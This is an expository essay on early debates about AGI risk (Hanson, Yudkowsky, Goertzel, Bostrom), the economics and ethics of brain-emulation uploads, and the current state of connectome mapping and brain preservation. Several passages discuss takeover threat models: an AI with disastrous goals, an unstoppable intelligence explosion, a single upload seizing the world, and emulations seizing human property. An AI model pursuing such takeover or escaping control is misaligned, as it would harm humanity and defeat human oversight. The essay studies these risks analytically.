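Whether one project outruns the others or all advance together affects how much risk to expect. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of producing an AI with disastrous goals. If one project outruns the others, everyone's fate depends on its AI, and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. If all ten advance together, the chance that at least one AI has disastrous goals is about 65 per cent, but the other AIs may be able to contain it. The chance that all ten go wrong is one in ten billion.

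Hanson's future would therefore have more failures, but people would be more likely to survive them. That advantage would be lost if one bad system could do irreparable harm before the others responded. It would also shrink if the projects made the same mistakes, and the leaks that Hanson welcomed would spread a design's flaws as well as its strengths.

Hanson did not expect an even race to preserve today's values either. In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, he argued that it hardly matters whether our descendants are machines or flesh, because in either case they may have greater powers and different values. Parents have always had this worry, he wrote, and have responded by trying to pass on their own values. He and Yudkowsky did agree on cryonics for themselves. The book's postscript includes Hanson's post on the subject, "We Agree: Get Froze".

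### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel worked in both camps. He was trying to build AGI, he chaired Humanity+, and from 2007 to 2010 he held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute. In 2008 the Institute helped pay for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, but lost interest after its leadership changed. When he blogged about his work in 2010, readers influenced by the Institute told him they hoped he would fail, because they believed his success would kill everyone.

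He replied that October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe will very probably bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity. He denied that anyone had shown this to be likely, and since he could find no clear written argument for it, he rebuilt one from what people around the Institute said:

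1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself explosively, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless its design is provably friendly, an AGI that does this will very probably not respect people's right to exist.

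Goertzel found the first premise plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds. He doubted the other three. Human values have kept changing throughout history, which suggested to him that they are robust. He thought an intelligence explosion was possible, but only after an AGI had obviously matched a very intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He also thought nobody could estimate the odds in the fourth premise before experimenting with early AGIs.

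He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would depend on a theory of physics that scientists might later revise, and on a precise definition of friendliness, which nobody had. He proposed building artificial toddlers and household robots, and studying their ethics as well as their abilities. People could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to protect them from dangerous technology.

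One commenter told Goertzel that going ahead with AGI without being certain it was safe amounted to "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel replied that anyone who held back beneficial AGI because of speculative fears was "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure diseases and greatly extend life.

Readers of the community blog LessWrong discussed the essay in a thread titled *Ben Goertzel* (2010). One argued that a highly intelligent AI would need empathy because it would gain more from endless cooperation with humans than from destroying them. Another asked him how much empathy he had for a gut bacterium. A third appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that both parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Nesov answered that the principle applies to a choice between trading with people and ignoring them, but a powerful AI could also turn them into something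 more productive, an option that human traders mostly lack. His answer defeats the appeal to trade only if the AI is strong enough to overpower everyone.

Other readers shared Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument. *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010), also on LessWrong, called on the Institute to set out its reasoning mathematically and give the probabilities behind it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had similar doubts. He wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits but that the Institute was not a strong choice for donors. In the comments, he objected that most arguments for putting existential risk first would sound equally good whatever the facts were.

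Goertzel was right that a possibility can be frightening without being probable, but an argument for caution does not need a high probability. If all future lives count, even a small chance of extinction could justify a long delay, whereas someone who cares mainly about people like Goertzel's grandmother would need the chance to be larger. His plan also requires early AGIs to stay weak enough to study, so it depends on the question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky. The nanny's builders would also have to make a very powerful AGI safe before it could protect anyone. A commenter on *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* thought that Anissimov, the Institute's media director, was right to challenge Goertzel's certainty that he could design one.

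In January 2012, Muehlhauser and Goertzel looked for common ground in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Muehlhauser thought they both believed that involuntary death is bad and avoidable, and that AGI might destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happens to it. They soon disagreed about whether a goal can be stupid in itself. Goertzel felt that a mind that reshaped every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser replied that the goal is stupid only by the standards of someone who wants something else.

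### New institutes and new recruits

Meanwhile, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge were beginning to study existential risk. Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which dates from 2005. Mensing (2012) reports in *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* that the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Fox dated the centre to early 2013 and assumed it was thriving. A commenter told him that it had existed since mid-2012 and had received plenty of press coverage but no funding, although it had just applied for a large grant with the Oxford institute.

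The new institutes shared people and donors with the old one. Tallinn helped match donations to the Singularity Institute in the winter of 2010–11 and spoke at its last two Summits. Hanson was a research associate at Oxford. Academics could now work on the dangers of AI without joining a movement that also promoted immortality.

The Singularity Institute had also found a new way to recruit. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, using his earlier posts on how to reason well, and many of the Institute's visiting fellows first heard of the Institute there. Fox had considered this work on rationality a distraction from AI, since he had just come across the Institute's website in 2005. A commenter explained that writing about future technology had not attracted enough people who could think sensibly about it, and Fox conceded that LessWrong had done much better. In 2012 the Institute handed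 its rationality training to a separate body, the Center for Applied Rationality.

Recruitment probably separated the camps as much as doctrine did. Singularity University attracted executives and entrepreneurs who wanted to use new technology, while many newcomers to the Institute found it through essays on reasoning and had never belonged to the transhumanist movement. One of Fox's commenters was delighted to see the Summit go because he found it bizarre to give stage time to people who did not really agree with the Institute.

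Fox was right that the two organisations had not fought any "Singularity Wars". They settled the confusion over their names with a sale and planned to keep producing some of the Summits together. Goertzel, who advised both, still praised the Summits in the essay that attacked the Scary Idea. But Fox supported the Institute, and he judged mainly by the absence of a dispute over a word. Goertzel had met real hostility two years earlier, when he was trying to build AGI. Singularity University only taught people about new technology, so even someone who fully accepted the Scary Idea had little reason to want it to fail.

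## Whether emulated people would be a safer route than artificial intelligence

Some of the technophiles who feared AI hoped that uploading would make the future safer as well as extend lives. An AI's designers have to give it goals, and a mistake in those goals could kill everyone. An emulation of a decent person would start out with that person's goals, so nobody would have to define them. Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that in an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. The audience was not neutral, since Randal Koene had argued for emulation at the same event.

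Whether they were right depends partly on how millions of emulated people would live and behave. Robin Hanson had been working on that question since the early 1990s.

### The economics of copying workers

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), published in the Extropians' magazine, assumes that AI is so hard that computers will be powerful enough to run a human mind long before anyone can program one. Neuroscientists might meanwhile learn to copy a brain part by part without understanding how it thinks, much as programmers can move software to a new machine without knowing how it works.

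He asked readers to imagine an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, and she agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to find life worth living. The copy could even start in debt and pay for its computer and body out of its wages. So copying continues until lawyers' pay falls to the lowest amount that any such upload will accept. Most uploads could refuse to be copied without changing the result, as long as a few agreed and did not conspire to keep wages up. High pay increases the number of human lawyers slowly, because people have to grow up and train, but a copy can start work at once.

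An invented example shows how wages can fall sharply while output rises enormously. Suppose a country has a million workers who each earn $100,000 a year. Wages make up half of its $200 billion output, and the other half goes to the owners of land, buildings and machines. If these stay fixed in quantity, each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Assume that output grows with the square root of the number of workers. Now suppose uploads do every job, and each costs $10,000 a year in hardware and power. Firms add workers until one more would add only $10,000 a year to output, which happens at 100 million workers.

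| | Before copying | Hardware at $10,000 a year | Hardware at $5,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1 million | 100 million | 400 million |
| Yearly wage | $100,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Total output | $200 billion | $2 trillion | $4 trillion |
| Share going to wages | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Share going to owners | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $2 trillion |

If hardware costs $10,000, the uploads spend their whole wage to keep running. A human who lived on her salary loses at least 90% of it, while the owners' income rises tenfold. In practice the uploads would also build more factories and computers, so output would keep growing.

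Hanson therefore advised readers to own shares and property and, if possible, to trade part of their future wages for such assets. He thought the change could make almost everyone better off, but only people who own capital or receive some of the proceeds would benefit. He admitted that many might fail to prepare and that governments often fail to make bargains of this kind. If politicians had to act, he wanted them to tax uploads and copies and compensate the losers. He argued that a ban would only move the work to another country, and that delay would make matters worse because computers would keep improving in the meantime. Uploads would then be cheaper and faster when they arrived, the change would be more sudden, and the first few would have a greater advantage over everyone else.

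His book *The Age of Em* (2016), which calls emulations "ems", describes this society in far more detail. Employers copy only the best workers, so most of the trillions of ems descend from a small number of humans. The economy doubles about once a month, compared with roughly every fifteen years now. The age lasts only a year or two, but fast ems experience thousands of years in that time. Hanson claimed only that, if his main assumptions held, his analysis would usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations.

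The economist Bryan Caplan, in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, called the forecast that the economy would double every month the book's "single craziest claim". Hanson had based the forecast partly on a 3D printer that makes about half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. Caplan answered that zoning laws and scarce resources would slow everything down, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that people could have raised similar doubts before farming or industry. The fall in wages doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only that a copy cost less than a human worker's pay.

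### Whether such lives would be worth living

Hanson does not regard this future as a dystopia. He argues that uploads can live in comfortable virtual houses without hunger, illness or dirt. They would live near subsistence, but so have most humans and almost all animals. Uploads who copy themselves despite low wages show that they prefer many poorer copies to one rich one, just as parents accept the expense of children. Hanson compares the end of a short-lived copy to being too drunk at a party to remember it later, and he expects uploads who see it that way to outnumber those who don't. He also asks readers to look at the era as its inhabitants would, since farmers would have found industrial life just as strange.

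In *Book Review* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander describes one arrangement such a society would allow. A firm lets one em spend every day on holiday. Each morning it makes a thousand copies of him, puts them to work for 24 hours and then deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant leisure, yet 99.9 per cent of the ems are working at any moment. People who believe that each branch of an uploaded mind is a separate person would count a thousand deaths a day. The copies might not object, but that is weak evidence that deletion is harmless when the firm has chosen workers who don't object.

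Alexander accepts that a world of happy people working eighteen hours a day is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds, but he argues that people value more than material security, and that *Brave New World* also has full employment. He worries more about employers altering their workers. Psychiatric drugs can already suppress sexual desire or sharpen concentration, and in software an engineer could produce such effects precisely, without harming a body. Hanson expected little slavery, partly because employers could hire free ems for subsistence wages. Alexander thinks a worker whose boss controls the reward centre of his brain would be more abject than a slave.

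Caplan asks why employers who can copy anyone wouldn't copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If they did, Hanson's comparisons with ordinary people would mostly fail. Caplan also thinks owners would use pain and the threat of death, because an em, unlike a free worker, might be unable to quit. In a post for Econlib (2016), he argues that the one selfish reason masters normally have for restraint is that they don't know how much a worker can really do. With ems, they could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what those copies achieve, and demand as much from the rest. In a second Econlib post (2016), he predicts that people would treat ems much as they treat characters in a video game.

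Hanson replied that he had never ruled out slavery, but saw no good reason to expect it for most ems. He wrote that threats of pain seem to help with routine physical labour but not with work that needs care or initiative. He thinks the best models for ems are the few hundred most productive people alive, and he doubts that torture would improve their work. This is a good reply about employers who want skilled work, but it doesn't address owners who are cruel or who want test subjects rather than workers.

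### What emulation might gain in safety

Salamon, who worked on the question with Carl Shulman, was more interested in what emulated people could do before anyone built AI than in wages. Salamon argued in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that people already understand human behaviour fairly well, so they could choose candidates and design institutions in advance. Emulation might also give researchers more time to work on safety. The United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the nuclear bomb. If a project with such a lead ran its researchers a thousand times faster than a brain, they would have 4,000 subjective years before the rival caught up.

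Computers would also seem slow to a fast upload, which could think for a long time about each experiment. It would therefore have more reason to understand an AI in theory than to build one by brute force. Operators could test an upload repeatedly from the same saved state and give it a role in which it behaved predictably. Salamon compared this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether anyone is watching, and acknowledged that moral objections might rule it out.

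The 4,000 years seem less useful if uploaded minds deteriorate with age. Hanson warned in 1994 that an upload might go mad, or lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand years. The project could restart from younger back-ups, but each would have to learn its predecessors' work.

Bostrom compared the two routes in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on that part of the book, lists three possible advantages of emulation and Bostrom's doubts about each:

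- People understand human minds better than artificial ones. But they know little about how an altered emulation would behave, and engineers can design an AI to be understandable.
- Emulations would inherit human values. But a copy might be accurate enough to do a job without being accurate enough to preserve the person's character, and humans are often not very nice.
- The rise to superintelligence might be slower, which would give people more time to respond. But it would then be more likely to leave several powers competing with one another, which Bostrom thought bad.

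The reading group's organiser doubted that the change would be any slower, because emulation might also arrive abruptly. Hanson's early paper suggests one way this could happen. He expected almost-accurate brain models to go mad or attempt suicide. If so, a worker that anyone could copy might suddenly follow years of useless attempts.

Even faithful copies of ordinary people might be dangerous to the humans who were not uploaded. In 1994 Hanson asked why short people don't kill all the tall people. He answered that they live among tall people and know that some other group could be next, so he wanted uploads to live, trade and borrow alongside everyone else. Caplan pointed out that the risk would add up quickly. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be around 40 per cent, which implies about a hundred generations a year.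 Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. Caplan himself expected employers to choose ems too docile to rebel, and he hoped on balance that the age of em would come.

Groups of copies might be more dangerous than individuals. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour teams of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought such teams might override human values, but might also solve global coordination problems that ordinary people have failed to solve.

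### Brain-inspired AI and the second transition

Research on emulation might also produce AI first. Neuroscientists could discover some of the brain's working principles long before they could copy a whole brain, and programmers could use those principles to build "neuromorphic" AI, which wouldn't reproduce any particular person. Such an AI could have much of a human brain's ability without caring about what a person cares about. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, thought this would probably happen before researchers had produced even a distorted, roughly human emulation. He considered neuromorphic AI undesirable because its builders could succeed without fully understanding it. Salamon raised the same concern about emulation research, which needs better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. Progress in all three also speeds up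 brain-like AI.

If emulation came first, somebody could still build AI afterwards, and emulated researchers could do it faster than biological ones. Humanity would then go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Emulation would be the safer route only if it reduced the risk from AI by enough to make up for the danger of creating emulations. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe and that the arrival of emulations carries 10 per cent. If emulated researchers then cut the risk from AI to 20 per cent, the combined risk is 28 per cent, and developing emulation first is slightly safer. If they cut it only to 25 per cent, the combined risk is 32.5 per cent, and going straight to AI would have been safer.

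Bostrom suggested that the second transition, from emulation to AI, might be easier because AI would be less of a shock to a world that already contained vast numbers of fast minds, and its overseers would be closer to it in ability. The leading emulation project might also be far enough ahead to build AI without competitors interfering. He concluded that emulation would probably make the first transition safer but that its effect on the total risk was unclear. Emulation was a better choice for someone who doubted that unaided humans could learn to control AI, and who worried less about neuromorphic AI and a second transition.

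### Who would go first

Bostrom warned in 2002 that a single fast upload might take over the world. Even without a takeover, the first people to upload could shape what followed. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen might fill almost every job. He also suggested that many of these first uploads would be cryonics patients, if scientists could get legal permission to experiment on their brains more easily than on living ones. In that case, most future workers would be copies of people who had signed up to be frozen.

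Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, proposed deliberately choosing the first person to upload. They thought the upload would inevitably become superintelligent, and compared the choice to deciding what sort of god people want. Their candidate would be a competent researcher between 21 and 65 who is contented with life, dislikes conflict, cares about everyone's welfare and has little interest in power. They advised against a popular vote. They would accept only volunteers and train them over a long period, as NASA trained its astronauts, so that people with doubts could withdraw before the scan. They would also exclude anyone working on the project, along with their families, because staff might feel pressure to volunteer and colleagues could not judge them objectively.

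A committee might choose a gentle researcher as the first upload, but employers would select later volunteers for other qualities. In Hanson's account, lenders look for capable people with "extreme and pliable values" who will work for very little, because they are the most likely to repay the loan. The committee's choice would matter most if the first upload kept control of copying or became superintelligent before it had rivals. Otherwise, uploads as kind as the first might soon be rare.

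### The dangers to the uploads

A person who uploaded to survive would depend on whoever ran the computer. Hanson warned that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload could make millions of duplicates and force them to work in secret through torture, which would leave no mark on a body. He therefore expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid. Some might keep their brains in physical skulls that would self-destruct if anyone broke in, and refuse to travel as data without strong encryption.

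Consent is difficult even when everyone means well. Hanson's lawyer agrees to be copied, but the copy, who starts life in debt, cannot consent because she does not yet exist. Feygin and colleagues ask whether a volunteer could withdraw once the emulation was running as a separate individual. They fear that someone might regret uploading but find that ethical rules forbade switching the emulation off. On the view that each branch has its own life, the volunteer should not have the power to end the emulation's life anyway.

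An owner could also keep an upload alive while taking away much of what made survival worthwhile. Salamon mentions that a person could save a copy of herself in a productive mood and restart from it whenever her mood changed. A tyrant could likewise restart her from a loyal copy whenever she turned against him, and she would not remember having changed her mind.

An upload with savings might avoid having to work by running slowly. In Alexander's example, a year at normal speed costs $100 and the upload has only $10. At a thousandth of normal speed it needs 10 cents a year, which its $10 earns at 1 per cent interest. It could go on indefinitely, experiencing about a week every twenty years. But other uploads might fight a war in what felt to it like a few minutes, and it would have no time to react if someone destroyed the data centre. To live for millions of years, it would also need institutions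 that lasted as long.

### After AI pulled ahead

Hanson's future required emulation to arrive before AI. In a talk called *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how far their field had come in that time. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. At that pace, human-level AI would take two to four centuries, while he thought emulation might take about one. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside large surveys of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, and had not asked any neuroscientists about emulation. He added that engineers usually invent their own designs before they understand biology well enough to copy it, as with the Wright brothers' first plane, which did not flap its wings.

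AI has since advanced much faster than emulation, as Alexander expected. Large language models write fluently without reproducing anyone's brain, while neuroscientists have not yet fully emulated even a small animal's brain. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 Asimov Press essay, nonetheless predicts a human emulation within the next few decades. Its author took up the subject mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, hoping that AI with thought and behaviour taken directly from human brains would act more in line with human values. He is now "less certain about this assumption, given the velocity of AI development", and puts more weight on what emulations could do for medicine and neuroscience.

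His doubt seems justified, because emulated researchers can make AI safer only if they exist before AI becomes dangerous, or soon enough afterwards to help. There is also somewhat less reason to fear that emulation research would hasten AI, since AI companies have made rapid progress without it. Salamon suggested a different order, in which a limited AI helps people build emulations, who then design a more capable AI. This requires an AI that is strong enough to solve neuroscience but still safe to use, followed by a pause that competitors respect. Emulation is therefore most useful to people who want a long halt to AI development, because a halt might give neuroscientists the decades they need.

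Interest in linking emulation with AI safety has outlasted the original forecasts. Koene's Carboncopies Foundation held a workshop on the two subjects in March 2019. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) lists interviews with Jaan Tallinn, Anders Sandberg and Ben Goertzel, who disagreed about how dangerous AGI was likely to be.

Much of Hanson's economic analysis of uploads also applies to AI. If an AI can do a lawyer's job, its owner can copy it for the price of hardware, and human lawyers' wages will fall just as they would with uploads. Hanson noted in 1994 that the best preparation was to own capital, whether uploads or AI came first. But with AI, the copies need not include anyone who was once human, so the change would not bring anyone closer to surviving death.

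### Merging with AI

Some technophiles would rather join human brains to AI than replace them. Kurzweil expected people to merge with robots, and Vinge had hoped that links between brains and computers would let humans take part in what came next. Feygin and colleagues call a complete merger the final goal of intelligence augmentation. The biological brain would remain, at least at first, and supply the goals, while the machine supplied speed and memory. A merger appeals to people who want AI soon, because they could share in its powers without anyone having to scan a brain.

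Yudkowsky rejects merging with AI as an answer to the danger. Somebody has to build the AI before anyone can merge with it, and if it has bad goals, connecting it to a brain gives it access to a person without correcting those goals. If its goals are good, people are already safe from it without merging. A gradual merger might avoid this problem by keeping each addition weak enough for its user to control, but it would then have to keep pace with companies that build AI without a human attached.

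Bostrom wrote that no enhancement would allow people "to keep up with the machines", because the limits of machine hardware lie far beyond those of any biological brain. He expected cleverer humans to make AI arrive sooner, since they would be better at computer science. He still favoured enhancing human intelligence, preferably through genetic engineering and better institutions, because he wanted more competent people in charge when AI came. An emulation would not be tied to biological hardware, but it would start with the brain's tangled design. Anyone who rebuilt it to compete with AI might remove the human values that had made it seem safe.

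## How close brain emulation has come

Robin Hanson's copied workers and Anna Salamon's fast safety researchers both depend on someone emulating a human brain. The work has five steps. Technicians preserve the brain before it decays, then scan it with microscopes. Software and human checkers trace each neuron through the images to find which cells it connects to. Modellers turn this map into a program that calculates how the cells would fire, then run it with a real or simulated body that provides sensory input and carries out movements. They also need recordings from living brains to adjust and check the program.

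Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a technical roadmap for brain emulation in 2008, when the idea was still largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews progress over the next seventeen years. It keeps the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, and an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If a friend asked it about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer, while an emulation would either remember the event or report that it had no such memory. By this standard, Moravec's portable computer, which learns to imitate its owner, would not produce an emulation.

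The field is small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulating brains.

### Mapping the wiring

To map a brain's connections, technicians usually preserve it with chemicals, slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers published the first map of a whole nervous system, that of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, in 1986. The adult fruit fly's brain followed in 2024, and a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in 2025. The table compares the largest maps listed by Zanichelli and colleagues with the size of each brain.

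| Animal | Neurons | Largest map that shows individual synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten individuals |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain, with about 50 million connections |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex (0.2% of the brain), with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex (0.00007% of the brain), with 16,000 cells |

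The mouse sample contains nearly as many neurons as the whole fly brain and about ten times as many synapses. But people have checked only a small fraction of the mouse neurons, and they have fully checked only 104 neurons in the human sample.

Human proofreading used to be the main expense in mapping a brain's connections. According to an Asimov Press essay, the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated in 2023 that imaging a complete mouse connectome would take twenty electron microscopes, running in parallel, about five years and cost $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, or 96 to 99 per cent of the total, and the whole project could last 17 years. In 2026 the essay estimated that the same map would take about five years and cost $100 million.

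He attributes the fall to three techniques. In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a polymer that swells it to twenty times its normal size, so light microscopes can pick out the connections. The non-profit E11 Bio developed protein barcodes that make each neuron light up in a distinct colour, which helps tell neighbouring cells apart. In 2025, Google released PATHFINDER, a program that traces neurons and catches most of the errors people used to look for.

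The new estimate is a forecast and assumes that prices will keep falling steeply. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing one neuron at $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. Mapping a mouse brain for $100 million would mean spending $1.43 per neuron, about a seventieth of the zebrafish figure, even though mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated in shape. PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take more than seven million hours, so finishing in five years would take about 170 such operations running in parallel. Zanichelli and colleagues were more cautious and judged that better software had made complete maps affordable for volumes of about a cubic millimetre. The most ambitious projects they described were aiming for ten cubic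 millimetres.

At $1.43 per neuron, a human connectome would still cost more than $120 billion. The images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, about two thousand times as much storage as those of a mouse brain. More money and better machines may overcome these obstacles, since fixed tissue keeps for as long as the imaging takes.

### What the wiring leaves out

The largest gap is between knowing which neurons connect and knowing what each connection does. Electron microscopes show where the synapses are but reveal little about which chemical a synapse releases, which receptors respond to it, or which ion channels make a cell easy or hard to excite. Those details determine how strong a connection is and how it behaves over time.

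Suppose neurons A and B each form ten synapses with neuron C, which fires when it receives 15 units of input. The two connections look the same on the map. But if each of A's synapses delivers two units and each of B's delivers one, only A can make C fire by itself. If B's synapses are inhibitory, B will keep C from firing. Learning can change all these numbers, so a program with the right wiring and the wrong strengths might lack the person's memories, or might not work as a brain at all.

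A map of a brain's wiring can leave much about how the brain works unexplained. Neuroscientists have had such a map for the roundworm for forty years, and their models now reproduce some of its behaviour, but they still have no complete emulation of it. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models of various animals on ten dimensions, and none did well on all ten.

Recordings of living brains could supply many of the missing numbers. Scientists can now collect about a hundred times as much data from neurons at one time as they could in 2008. They have recorded roughly 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain, half of the worm's neurons, and a million cells in a mouse's cortex. But the most common method tracks calcium levels, which usually change too slowly to show each separate signal, and sessions last only minutes or hours. By September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent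 of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously.

The problem is worse for someone who hopes to be uploaded, because a preserved brain has no activity to record, and scientists cannot record a whole human brain cell by cell before death. Modellers would have to infer how each cell behaved from its structure and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to learn the rules for doing this in worms, fish and flies, where they can map and record the same animal, and then apply them to mammals. This could work if the rules carry over, but nobody yet knows which details matter. Candidates include hormones, direct electrical junctions between neurons, and the glial cells around them.

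Moravec tried to predict when uploading would arrive from the speed of computers, but speed now looks like a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern chip could do the calculations for a mouse brain fast enough if the model used simple neurons. The model would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, though, and the chip has less than a third of a terabyte, so engineers would have to link several. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Asimov Press, the model ran at 1/120 of normal speed. The team had guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, a scan far too coarse to show single cells, and had given each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. The model therefore contained almost none of the detail that would distinguish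 his mind from anyone else's.

### The virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself, and began to eat. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly describes the fly as a combination of models that other teams had already published.

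Philip Shiu and colleagues had built the brain model from the 2024 connectome. Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering and co-authored the 2025 report on brain emulation. Each of the model's roughly 140,000 neurons adds up the signals it receives, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The modellers inferred which synapses excite neurons and which inhibit them. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the neurons that control feeding. Asimov Press reports that this activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well.

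The virtual fly's walking came from controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate a real fly's gait, not from the connectome. Eon used these controllers with a published virtual body that has 87 joints. A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and Eon's team used only a few of them to direct the controllers. Two steered, one set the forward speed, and others started grooming or feeding. The team chose by hand how strongly each one affected the body. Eon compares this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without modelling the engine.

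A separate published model of the fly's visual system sent signals into the simulated brain, but Eon calls these "decorative" because they hardly affected what the fly did. The simulated fly found its food by taste. It also could not learn and lacked most of the internal states, such as hunger and arousal, that make a real fly respond differently to the same stimulus at different times.

Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington posted a preprint about a virtual fly with a worm's brain. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains that her team connected a simulated roundworm connectome to the fly's body. They used deep reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, to teach an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked, so a lifelike walk is poor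 evidence that a simulated brain is accurate.

Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said researchers could use the same kind of test to see whether a randomly wired network would do as well. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thought any random network connected to Eon's virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly, and said Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its model was more accurate than a random network. The Transmitter says Eon also used reinforcement learning, whereas Eon describes controllers trained by imitation. On either account, the fly's ability to walk came from training the controllers.

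These objections are weaker against Shiu's earlier brain model, because experimenters could check its predictions about particular neurons against real flies. Shiu told The Transmitter that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. In its own account, Eon also warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

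In June 2026 researchers published a map of the fly's entire nervous system, including the connections with the body that earlier brain maps had omitted. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally, because local circuits control much of it. If human bodies are at all similar, an upload may need a model of more than the brain.

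### Preserving a brain for later

Someone who is dying now might have their brain preserved until neuroscientists solve these problems. The chemicals that conventional cryonics uses to prevent ice also draw water out of the brain, which shrinks it and makes it hard to tell under a microscope whether the neural connections are still intact. In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, technicians first pump in a fixative that binds the proteins in place, then add the protective chemicals and cool the brain for long-term storage. But no existing technology can undo the fixative's bonds, so reviving the patient would require emulation or some form of molecular nanotechnology that does not yet exist.

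The method has worked well in animals. McKenzie and colleagues describe a prize that the non-profit Brain Preservation Foundation offered for preserving an entire brain well enough for people to follow its connections. The judges sampled many regions and checked that they could trace neurons from their synapses for long distances without a break. A team at the company 21st Century Medicine won with a rabbit's brain in 2016 and a pig's in 2018. When McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody had shown the same quality across a whole human brain.

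The start-up Nectome set out to offer the method to people. It planned to connect terminally ill customers to life support and embalm them under anaesthesia while they were still alive. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* (2018) quotes a co-founder as saying that "product-market fit is people believing that it works". Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome, the 100% fatal brain freeze startup* (2018) reports that the company had already taken deposits, including one from Sam Altman.

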